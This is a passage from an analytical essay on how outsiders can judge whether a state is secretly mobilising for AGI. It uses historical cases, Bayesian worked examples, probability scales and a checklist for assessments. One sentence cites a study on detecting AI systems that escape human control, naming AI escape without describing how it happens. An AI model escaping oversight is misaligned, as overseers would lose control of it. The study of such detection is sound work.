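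A smaller staff would also be less likely to leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member of a secret project has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of telling an outsider, and that they decide independently. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 63% with 2,000 researchers, and about 10% with 200 researchers and many AI agents. This matters because Scher lists whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects.

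AI agents would not remove the staffing trace entirely. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them were building or operating plants. A large AI project would still need electricians, guards and technicians. But these workers have no scientific reputation, so outsiders would not notice their absence from journals and conferences.

As AI agents do more of the research, an analyst should give less weight to the fact that a country's leading researchers are still at their usual posts. The agents need chips to run on, so some of the evidence shifts from staff lists to chip sales and electricity use, though neither shows what the chips are used for.

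### The Genesis Mission

Officials and journalists have compared two recent programmes to the Manhattan Project: the American Genesis Mission and China's effort to build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on advanced chips.

| Sign | Genesis Mission | China's EUV effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled resources | Federal supercomputers and data on one platform | Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes across the country |
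| Legal compulsion | None; companies join by agreement | No known orders to firms |
| Priority over others | Disputed reports that research funds are moving to it | Unknown |
| Reassigned staff | Fellowships and placements | Huawei sends staff to sites around the country |
| New secrecy | Checks on users and data, but public awards | Classified work under false names |
| Size | More than $5 billion | Thousands of engineers, unknown budget |
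| Deadline | 270 days for a first demonstration, a decade for the main goal | Working chips by 2028 |

Outsiders learned of the Genesis Mission because the American government publicised it. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which compares it to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The accompanying announcement, the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), describes "a historic mobilization of resources" and cites the Apollo programme as an inspiration.

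The order contains some features of a concentrated programme. It made the energy secretary responsible for implementation within the Department of Energy and set short deadlines: 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to find computing resources and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one challenge. But seven passages make the work depend on money from Congress, and none gives officials new powers over companies. A list of 20 or more challenges is also much less focused than a project to build a bomb. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the main goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade, which would be hard even to measure.

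The sums are small for a sprint. If the agencies spent in a single year the whole $5 billion they have committed, it would be about 4% of the Manhattan Project benchmark. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that eleven companies have promised another $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia. The pledges consist of tools and computing credits rather than cash, so the total depends on how the companies price their own products.

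The money is also divided among many small projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. One funding competition offered $293 million, and Wilkinson reports that it produced 278 initial awards, so the average award could not have been much above $1 million.

Statements by Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, suggest that it is not a sprint project with first claim on the nation's resources. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that he has complained of a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing capacity. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said Congress would have to increase research funding and write the mission into law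 for the effort to last.

The best evidence of mobilisation is the reports that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed them in November 2026, as Zhang describes. If the reports are right, other science is losing money to the mission, which is what separates mobilisation from support. Critics also point to the administration's cuts at federal science agencies, but that money did not necessarily go to Genesis. An analyst could compare the Energy Department's grants in each field before and after the launch, and check whether officials who cancelled grants gave Genesis as the reason. Unless these checks show large transfers, the mission is state support, though described in unusually grand language.

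### China's effort to build chip machines

Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

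The insiders made the comparison to the Manhattan Project, and the working conditions they described make it understandable. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and met former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Some Huawei employees slept at work and could not go home during the week. Huawei kept its teams apart so that few people knew the whole plan.

Reuters relied mainly on two unnamed people who knew the project, and other sources confirmed parts of their account. Reuters also found supporting public records. The team of Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An optics institute in Changchun had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. Older ASML equipment was for sale on a Chinese auction site.

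From these records alone, a careful analyst could have established that state institutes were working hard on EUV and paying well for expertise, but not that the Shenzhen prototype existed. Even so, the patents and adverts show that a secret project can leave traces when it has to recruit people, buy parts and let scientists claim credit.

The secrecy is consistent with an urgent national project, but the team also had reason to hide former ASML employees bound by confidentiality agreements and, according to Reuters, parts from Japan that were under export restrictions. The signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan show that the state was attracting many of these people rather than ordering them to come. Outsiders don't know the budget, so they cannot tell whether the effort meets the 0.4% benchmark.

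Still, the EUV effort looks much more like mobilisation than the Genesis Mission does. It has one technical goal, a deadline a few years off and thousands of engineers under central coordination. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, as the leader of the wider semiconductor strategy. Evidence of what other programmes gave up is missing, with one possible exception. A Financial Times report, summarised in Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), describes Huawei as funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. If SMIC had to accept worse machines than it would have chosen, it sacrificed output for the national goal.

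The project aims for independence in chipmaking, which also serves phones and weapons, so it is not evidence of a sprint to AGI. Because the machines might not work before 2030, a government would have good reason to build them if it expected a long contest over AI, but little reason to count on them if it expected AGI within two or three years.

By autumn 2026 people were discussing EUV work openly. Huawei executive Richard Yu told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on older ones, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026) ("Richard Yu: EUV machines are key to making advanced chips, and China is now developing them"). The start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype light source and promised a commercial product within three to five years.

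Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could produce a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that announcements of progress were partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-backed projects have to show results and that publicity attracts funding. Public claims of success are therefore weak evidence of how well the work is going. Doubts about the machine are also weak evidence of how hard the state is trying, because governments sometimes mobilise for projects that fail.

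### Strategic Computing, which started too early

The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative, one of the programmes that followed Japan's fifth-generation announcement, had much of the ambition of a sprint. In 1983 its planners at DARPA drew up a schedule linking faster chips, new computer designs and advances in vision, speech and reasoning to military products such as a system to help naval commanders manage battles. To a foreign reader, the schedule would have looked like the first of Levin and Maas's signals, a set of mapped-out sub-problems.

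Machine vision and reasoning turned out to be much harder than DARPA had assumed in its roadmap, and the agency abandoned its plan for a coordinated advance before the decade was over. Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA had only a primitive idea of what AGI would require and mistakenly believed that it was on the runway. A government's roadmap is good evidence of what its officials believe, but they may be mistaken about the science.

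The initiative's budget would have been a better guide to the level of effort. It cost about $100 million a year, when 0.4% of US GDP was around $17 billion. A Soviet analyst who reported an American sprint to build thinking machines would have been right about the ambition but overstated the effort more than a hundredfold.

Levin and Maas reply that premature attempts are no reason to relax, because one success in ten sprints would still be enormously important. They are right about that danger, but false alarms are dangerous too. Levin and Maas also warn that a state may sprint merely because it thinks its rival can.

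### Biopreparat, which outsiders largely missed

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its work on them. Much of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation set up around 1974 that officially served the civilian drugs industry. It did make vaccines and medicines, but by the 1980s it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, some of whom were turning plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons.

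Western governments had some warning. Satellites photographed suspicious facilities, and in 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet military was breaking the treaty, but they largely missed Biopreparat and the scale of its work. They learned of both in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

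Biopreparat had state orders, reassigned staff and extreme secrecy, but its civilian cover hid these signs. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for weapons or for vaccines, much as the same chips can serve an army or a hospital. A foreign visitor who saw the equipment would have needed to know what was inside it to tell what it was being used for.

The Biopreparat case also weakens Levin and Maas's 2020 argument that a secret American or Chinese sprint would presumably have started persistent rumours, and that there were none. Biopreparat kept most of its secret for about fifteen years, even though its workforce may have been larger than today's whole population of frontier AI researchers. The argument remains strong for a project of the size that Berg and Ho describe because, unlike a drugs factory, it would need 18 GW of electricity and millions of chips from a handful of suppliers. It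 is much weaker for a smaller effort hidden among ordinary data centres.

Identifying such a programme also depends on whether insiders can leave the country. Pasechnik could defect because the Soviet authorities had let him travel to France on business. China's travel controls on AI staff may make defection harder.

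## Combining the evidence into a judgement

As the Biopreparat case shows, a search that finds nothing cannot rule out a secret programme. It should still lower an analyst's estimate, and the analyst can calculate by how much:

1. State the prior odds, meaning the odds before considering the new evidence.
2. Give each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio (its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival).
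3. Group evidence that has the same origin, and treat each group as one piece of evidence.
4. Multiply the prior odds by the ratios.
5. Repeat the sum with other plausible numbers, and report the range of results.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret AGI programme. A search of tenders, job adverts and satellite pictures would find such a programme 60% of the time. If there is no programme, the search still has a 5% chance of turning up something that looks like one. The search finds nothing, which has a probability of 0.4 if the programme exists and 0.95 if it does not:

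prior odds = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.111

likelihood ratio = 0.4 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.421

new odds = 0.111 × 0.421 ≈ 0.047

new probability = 0.047 ÷ 1.047 ≈ 4.5%

The empty search cuts the estimate by more than half. A discovery would have changed it much more, raising it from 10% to 57%, because the ratio would have been 0.6 ÷ 0.05, or 12.

The 60% is the hardest number to justify. Nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). But they can enter declared sites and measure what is there, and nobody has such rights over AI. An analyst could test a search on known projects and count how many it finds, but this would probably overstate the detection rate because known projects are easier to find than secret ones.

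The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Prior | Chance of finding a real programme | Estimate after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 60% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 15.6% |

A report should therefore give a range of about 1–16%, with 4.5% as the central estimate. Repeating the same search would not narrow the range much, because if the programme's managers never publish tenders, a second search of the tenders will miss the programme too.

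### Three reports built on one dataset

Suppose the search did find something, and the estimate rose to 57%. Two other organisations then publish reports that reach the same conclusion from the same dataset. If the analyst treats all three reports as independent, the combined ratio is 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728, and the estimate rises to 99.5%.

That is far too high, because data that misled the first team would probably mislead the others. The analyst should ask how likely the second report was, given the first. Suppose the second team would agree 95% of the time if the programme exists and 80% of the time if it does not. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2, and the estimate rises only from 57% to 61%. The second report adds some evidence because the second team might have caught a mistranslation.

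The 2026 stories about travel curbs on Chinese AI staff mostly repeated what Bloomberg's unnamed sources said, so they count as one piece of evidence. The State Council's published rules come from a different source, so they should get their own likelihood ratio. Comparing separately collected sets of PLA notices can confirm the translations, but every set depends on what the PLA chooses to publish, so agreement between them is not evidence about secret purchases.

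### Does analysis of competing hypotheses help?

Intelligence agencies often teach analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) instead of this kind of calculation. In ACH, which Heuer developed, analysts use a table to compare each hypothesis with the evidence. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies counts as the most likely, even if more evidence supports another.

This scoring rule favours hypotheses that can explain anything. A secret programme is consistent with official denials, missing documents and searches that find nothing, so an analyst will rarely mark anything against it. Suppose five professors in one field stop publishing, and the analyst marks this as inconsistent with ordinary state support. If nothing else counts against either hypothesis, the secret programme ranks first. But if its prior probability was 10% and the professors' silence is three times as likely under a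 secret programme as under ordinary state support, Bayes' theorem gives it a probability of only 25%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others.

In one trial, 50 intelligence analysts, half of them trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), were given a puzzle with four hypotheses and twelve clues. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their reasoning was less consistent. The comparison was imperfect, because 80% of the untrained group drew up a table like the one used in ACH anyway, and most of the trained group ignored the instruction to count only the clues inconsistent with each hypothesis. ACH did help analysts recognise which clues were informative, but this did not improve their probabilities. Each analyst's four probabilities usually added up to far more than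 100%, and the much simpler step of adjusting them to total 100% cut the average error by about a third.

The puzzle supplied exact figures, which real cases never do, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented criminal cases with vague wording and sources of varying reliability. ACH again brought no benefit, although the participants were not analysts and the experiment could test only the coherence of their answers, not their accuracy. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious made the error worse, so an analyst who relies on ACH may be especially likely to count three reports on one dataset as three findings.

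The layout of the ACH table may be part of the problem. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 161 university staff and students. Putting the hypotheses in rows reduced confirmation bias, here meaning a reliance on supporting evidence alone, but Heuer's layout, which puts them in columns, did not. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show the bias, so ACH may be meant to correct a bias that many analysts do not have.

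These short experiments used artificial problems, and none resembles a long investigation of a foreign government. Still, they give no reason to use ACH to reach a probability. Its table is useful for listing rival explanations and finding evidence that fits all of them. The analyst should then estimate ratios, check that the probabilities add up to 100%, and compare the result with colleagues' separate estimates.

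### Words for probability and confidence

Most assessments use words instead of percentages to express likelihood. American agencies are supposed to follow the scale in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015). British agencies use one set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which appears in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

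| US term | Meaning | UK term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

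The American and British probability scales use different terms for the same odds. A 42% chance that China has a secret programme is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more alarming. Readers also cannot assume that an author used either scale. A contributor to the security news site The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used the American framework.

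Confidence is separate from probability and describes how sound the basis for the probability is and how easily new information could change it. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering their information, their methods, and how complex and changeable the subject is. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

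Analysts also confuse probability with confidence. A paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) criticises agencies for defining confidence differently and seeming to choose "moderate" by default. It describes as nonsensical a forecast that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen, made with low confidence. The worked example could easily produce the same fault, because 4.5% on its own translates as "almost no chance", and nobody should write that about a search whose success rate is a guess. It would be better to write, "We judge that a secret programme is very unlikely, with a probability of about 1–16%. Our confidence is low because nobody has tested how often such searches succeed."

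### When the sources themselves change

An analyst who follows China over several years also has to allow for changes in what outsiders can read.

| Source | Change |
|---|---|
| Science ministry grants | After 2019 the ministry stopped giving the value of grants for its National Key Projects |
| Court judgments | From 2021 the courts published far fewer |
| Wind, a financial data provider | It closed its company registry to many foreign users by 2023 |
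| CNKI, the main academic database | In April 2023 it cut foreign access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks |
| Qichacha and Tianyancha, company databases | By 2023 both had shut out most foreign users |

Some of these changes were less complete or permanent than they first appeared. More than ten overseas users told Bloomberg (2023) that they could still get other data from Wind. CNKI access had reportedly returned by April 2024, according to Messingschlager's *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (2026), but Victor's *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) notes that some journals on national security stayed closed. The change at Qichacha also affected old research. American government reports had relied on its records, and The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) notes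 that outsiders can no longer easily check them.

Beijing may next restrict foreign access to Chinese AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use the models online, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release theirs openly. If fewer Chinese models can be downloaded, foreign researchers will know less about how they work, even if Chinese laboratories are doing as much work as before.

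A fall in published records may mean less activity or less disclosure. The courts show how far the two can diverge. Chinese prosecutors brought 12% more cases in 2022 than in 2017, yet the number of published judgments fell by 63% between 2020 and 2022. These figures come from MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* (2024), which also describes several ways to tell the difference:

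- **Look for gaps in serial numbers.** Chinese policy documents carry numbers, so if outsiders can find numbers 5 and 7, number 6 probably exists. By this method MERICS found that the State Council published 88% of its documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022.
- **Look for citations of missing documents.** Lower-level documents usually name the policies they carry out, even if nobody has published those policies.
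- **Test websites from inside and outside China.** Only 74% of links to 517 government websites worked from abroad, but explicit blocking explained just three percentage points of the failures. Faulty servers and congested connections explained most of the rest.
- **Check why old links are dead.** About 22% of a sample of policy links failed within two years, but officials had evidently removed only 2% of the documents from sites that still worked.

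Comparing AI with an unrelated subject in the same database also helps. If papers on AI and on crop science both fall by half in one month, the database has probably changed. If only the AI papers fall, the analyst still has to decide whether the cause is secrecy or inactivity, and needs a source that Chinese officials do not control. Victor gives the example of Taiwan's defence ministry, which reports PLA activity around the island whether or not Beijing does.

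Restrictions also make an empty search less informative. If they reduce the chance of finding a real programme from 60% to 20%, an empty search lowers the estimate in the worked example only from 10% to 8.6%. An analyst who still assumed a 60% chance would make the estimate too low.

A shortage of data can encourage speculation rather than caution. Victor finds that the lack of routine data on the PLA often leads to wildly variable speculation, and Tessa Baker of CSET told The China Project that lost access could lead people to exaggerate China's technical progress on the basis of hearsay. Claims are also harder to check, because Radio Free Asia (2024) found that researchers who still have access often refuse to describe how they get it, for fear of losing it. Messingschlager proposes that scholars publish statements of what they could and could not access. These could give dates and the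 kinds of records missing without revealing how the researcher got the rest.

### Deception and interests

Governments also try to influence what foreigners conclude. In July 1955 the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few heavy bombers over a Moscow air show several times, so that foreign guests mistook one group of aircraft for several. American analysts went on to forecast a far larger bomber fleet than the Soviet Union ever built.

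Exaggeration can deter an enemy or convince foreigners that sanctions are useless, while concealment avoids new sanctions and buys time. A government may do both, boasting about its chips while hiding how it got them. MERICS expects Beijing to show foreigners its big plans but not their often messy implementation, which would make its programmes look better organised than they are.

An analyst can allow for deception by asking how much the evidence would cost to fake. A government can announce a giant data centre for nothing, so the announcement is almost as likely if the project is a bluff as if it is real. A dummy site that draws 500 MW day and night would cost nearly as much to run as a real one. Human sources need the same scrutiny. An informant code-named Curveball falsely claimed to have worked on an Iraqi biological weapons programme, and his claims became a significant part of the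 case for the 2003 invasion.

The people who commission or sell assessments have interests too. Armed forces that report a growing threat can ask for more money. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) describes how companies that can still supply Chinese records gain customers when access tightens. In 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank that the United States faced a "compute gap", according to Obsolete. OpenAI stood to benefit if the government helped to close it. Others benefit from reassuring assessments. Nvidia loses sales if officials conclude that the PLA depends on its chips, and universities may lose research partners.

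A source's stake in a claim makes the claim less informative, though not necessarily false. If a company would warn of a Chinese lead 90% of the time when there was one and 60% of the time when there was not, its warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The documents behind the warning may deserve much more weight, so it is worth judging them separately. Independent funding can also help. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control, concluded that long-term funding from outside the industry mattered most. The case for such funding is just as strong for research on foreign states.

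### The costs of both errors

A mistaken finding that a state is mobilising can provoke it to mobilise. Suppose American officials wrongly conclude that China has begun a sprint to AGI, and start one themselves. Chinese leaders see the American project and respond with their own. American analysts then find real evidence of a Chinese sprint and believe they were right all along. Anyone reviewing the case later would have to set aside evidence that appeared after the American decision, because the mistake may have produced it.

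The missile gap shows how an error can affect elections and policy before anyone corrects it. Obsolete recounts that the alleged Soviet lead helped Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a large military build-up, but new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

Missing a real programme can be just as serious. According to Victor, American intelligence struggled to anticipate China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 2023 the Pentagon had to raise its forecast for the size of China's nuclear arsenal. A government that discovers a rival's AGI project late has less time to protect its networks or negotiate, and may panic.

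The Manhattan Project involved both dangers. Fear of a German bomb drove it, but Germany turned out to have no comparable project. After the Americans used the bomb, Stalin made the Soviet bomb project an urgent priority. The decision to start the Manhattan Project was still reasonable, because a German monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe.

The costs of each error belong in the decision, not in the probability. An analyst who reports 40% instead of 5% because a miss would be terrible leaves officials unable to weigh the danger for themselves. A simple rule keeps the two apart. A response is worthwhile if the probability of a real programme is greater than:

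cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a response is justified once the probability of mobilisation reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Each possible response has its own threshold. Buying more satellite pictures costs so little that a 1% chance may justify it. A crash programme has a much higher threshold, because launching one on a false alarm could start a race where none existed.

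In the worked example, the central estimate of 4.5% is below a 10% threshold, but the range of 1–16% extends above it. More evidence is therefore worth collecting, provided it comes from a different kind of source, such as chip sales. Suppose a search of sales records has the same 60% and 5% rates and is independent of the first search. Finding nothing would lower the central estimate to about 2% and finding something would raise it to 36%, so either result would make the decision much easier.

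### A checklist for other people's assessments

An assessment need not do well on every question below, but a bad answer to any of the first four can reverse its conclusion.

1. Which state, goal, level of effort and period does the claim cover?
2. Does the author compare mobilisation with ordinary state support, or only with doing nothing?
3. How likely was the conclusion before the new evidence, and does the author say so?
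4. Where did each piece of evidence originate, and how many separate origins remain after grouping?
5. Has the author turned a request into a purchase, a target into spending, or an announcement into a building?
6. Can readers see the original documents, in the original language or as dated copies?
7. Which statements come from records, and which are assumptions that fill a gap?
8. Did the author search for evidence against the claim, and how often would that search have succeeded?
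9. Did access to the sources change during the period, and could that explain the trend?
10. Would the state in question have wanted foreigners to see this evidence, and what would it have cost to fake?
11. Who paid for the assessment, and who gains if readers believe it?
12. Does the author give a probability or a defined term, with a range, and explain separately how firm its basis is?
13. What new fact would change the author's mind, and by when should it appear?
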